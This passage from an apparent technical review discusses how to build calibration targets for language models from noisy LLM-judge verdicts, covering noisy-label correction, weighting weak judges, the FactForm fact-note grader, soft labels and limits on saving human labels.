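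*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* tested this method on classifiers for four tabular datasets, with two to four simulated annotators. The researchers fitted three types of map to each dataset. Maps fitted to the averaged raw labels worsened calibration in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and map, while maps fitted to corrected labels improved it in 11. On data used to predict income, for example, a map that assigns one value to each range of confidence raised the calibration error from 0.066 to 0.092 with raw labels and lowered it to 0.008 with corrected ones.

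The simulated annotators made independent errors by design. The correction still helped on photographs labelled by real people, although nobody could be sure that its assumptions held there. The paper did not test language-model graders, whose errors are far from independent.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of a model's answers are correct and three judges with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1 always give the same verdict. All three accept the same 55% of the answers and reject the other 45%. Three perfect judges would produce exactly this pattern if 55% of the answers were correct, so the method estimates the judges' error rates as zero and corrects nothing. Real judges agree less than this, but the method will still treat any errors they share as evidence of accuracy.

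The method also assumes that a grader's error rates don't depend on the stated confidence. A judge that accepts the answering model's most confident mistakes violates this assumption too.

### Weak judges with known biases

Human labels can replace the assumption of independence if they show how the judges' verdicts relate to the truth. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a developer with such labels should keep weak judges as well as strong ones. In the simplest version, each judge has a single accuracy A and a weight of ln(A/(1 − A)). A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one right 70% of the time, because its negative weight reverses its verdict.

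Suppose three judges are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and half of all answers are correct. The first judge accepts an answer and the other two reject it. A majority vote would reject the answer. But the judges' weights are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85, so the weighted total is 2.20 − 0.41 + 0.85 = 2.64, which corresponds to a 93% probability that the answer is correct. That probability could be used directly as a soft label.

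Li proves that if a developer knows exactly how the verdicts relate to the truth, adding a judge cannot make the best possible probabilities worse. In practice this is of limited help, because the developer has to learn those relationships from a limited number of labels. The simple weights used to combine verdicts also treat judges as independent, so five near-copies of one judge would count five times. Li therefore adjusts the combined probability with another map fitted to the labels.

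In experiments on four benchmarks of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges, keeping all the judges usually gave a lower logarithmic loss than keeping only the most accurate. On RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 with the full panel and 0.013 with the best five. These figures are suspiciously good. On one benchmark, adjusting a single combined score raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. Another method reached the lowest loss the set-up allowed on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration data, but that wouldn't produce perfect predictions on separate test data. Both results may have occurred because nearly every item had the same correct label, so a map that always predicted this label would look almost perfect. The mathematical argument is therefore better support for keeping weak judges than the measured gains are.

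Labels can also correct the overconfidence of a correlated panel, but only on average. In the earlier study of nine judges, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. With enough labels, a developer could assign unanimous verdicts 91% confidence instead of near certainty. The model would still learn the same 91% for a myth that all the judges believe as for a well-known fact, because the panel accepts both unanimously.

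### Giving the judge independent facts

When judges share a myth, correcting their errors requires information they don't already have. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to provide it, after finding that judges with only a reference list reject many correct answers. For each question, a language model searches Wikipedia and writes a short note of relevant facts. The model doesn't see the answer being graded, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the search.

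The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns its choices into a score. An answer gets 1 if it matches a reference. Otherwise, it gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the judge uses its own knowledge, and the program gives 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". Intermediate scores apply to vague or incomplete answers, and a serious factual mistake cuts any score to a quarter. The judge's direct estimate of the probability that the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

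Feng and colleagues fixed this design before testing it on 998 new answers to trivia and search questions. People checked the facts in 400 of them, chosen to include every answer on which FactForm disagreed with the ordinary judges, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set. Balanced error is the average of a grader's mean error on correct answers and its mean error on wrong ones:

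| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average score for correct answers | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.077 | 0.985 |
| Judge with references, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.116 | 0.930 |

Of the eight graders compared with FactForm, the yes-or-no judge had the lowest balanced error. FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the yes-or-no judge but gave wrong ones almost three times as much credit (0.073 against 0.027). If each grader's errors depended only on correctness, confidence trained on FactForm's scores would range from 7% to 92%, and confidence trained on the yes-or-no verdicts from 3% to 80%. Training on FactForm's scores would give more accurate confidence for answers with more than about a 26% chance of being correct, and training on the yes-or-no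 verdicts would do so for the rest. A developer who mainly wants to catch wrong answers might therefore prefer the yes-or-no judge.

The facts account for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, well below 0.112, so the form contributed more than the facts did. Giving the note to the ordinary judges reduced their errors by 0.017 to 0.019.

The gain also depends on the references being incomplete. Where the dataset's own labels marked an answer correct, the yes-or-no judge did better than FactForm, with a balanced error of 0.192 against 0.244. A loosely worded note can support a wrong answer, and Wikipedia covers some subjects thinly. All the main results used one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge model, FactForm still ranked answers better than the ordinary judges did, but its balanced error was no lower.

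Cost probably wouldn't prevent FactForm's use in training. It cost $0.0034 per answer for two runs, compared with $0.0008 for an ordinary judge. Grading 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions, as in one pass through RLCR's main training set, would cost about $2,200 with FactForm, and less if all the responses to a question shared one note.

Feng and colleagues used the scores to choose between confidence rules, not to train a model. On the answers they had used to design FactForm, its scores led to the same rule as the human labels. On the 998 new answers, its scores narrowly missed the best rule, as did most of the other graders' scores.

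### Keeping the judge's doubt in the label

A yes-or-no verdict discards any information the judge has about its own uncertainty. In the FactForm test, the judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts had an AUROC of 0.894, while judges with the same references but a continuous or five-point scale reached 0.921 and 0.930, respectively. Their balanced errors were almost identical, so the graded scores were no more accurate on average, but they contained extra information about which answers were doubtful.

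But such a score is a good target only if it is calibrated, and judges' scores often aren't. Feng and colleagues found that when earlier versions of their graders replied "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers were correct. Treating these replies as rejections would set the target far too low, and even a target of 50% would be about 30 to 40 points too low. Discarding the answers would remove mostly correct ones from training and leave the model without guidance on the kind of answer the judge has trouble grading.

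A better target is the share of answers in each category that people judge correct. If 84% of the "cannot judge" answers in a labelled sample are correct, the developer can use 0.84 as the target. For a numerical score, the developer can fit a map to labels from the same task, as in the audit of judges' probabilities. But this approach cannot expose the judge's confident errors. A judge that confidently accepts the knuckle-cracking myth puts it in the same category as its well-founded verdicts, so the myth gets the same high target.

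### How many human labels can a judge save?

Most of these remedies need human labels, so it matters how much a judge can reduce the number needed. According to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), which Li cites, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed to estimate the model's accuracy.

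The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper show where the factor of two comes from. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and true correctness. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. In the earlier example with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, ρ² is 0.32, so 200 human labels are worth about 294.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. The verdicts are most informative if the judge rejects every wrong answer and a quarter of the correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.375 and each label counts for 1.6. If the judge instead errs on 20% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, each label counts for only 1.36. For a model with accuracy θ of at least one half, and a judge that is no more accurate than the model but still better than nothing, a label can count for at most 2θ, which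 approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

The limit concerns averages, such as the share of correct answers among those given with 90% confidence. It applies to checking whether training worked, but not to the number of labels a model needs to learn good confidence. If the check would take 100 human labels for each of eight groups of answers, a judge no more accurate than the model in any group can't reduce the total from 800 to below 400.

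A better-informed judge can save many more human labels. If a model is right half the time and a judge with good references misgrades only 2% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as about 13 human labels alone. The savings are smallest for the strongest models on questions without references, where the only available judge may have no more information than the model it grades.
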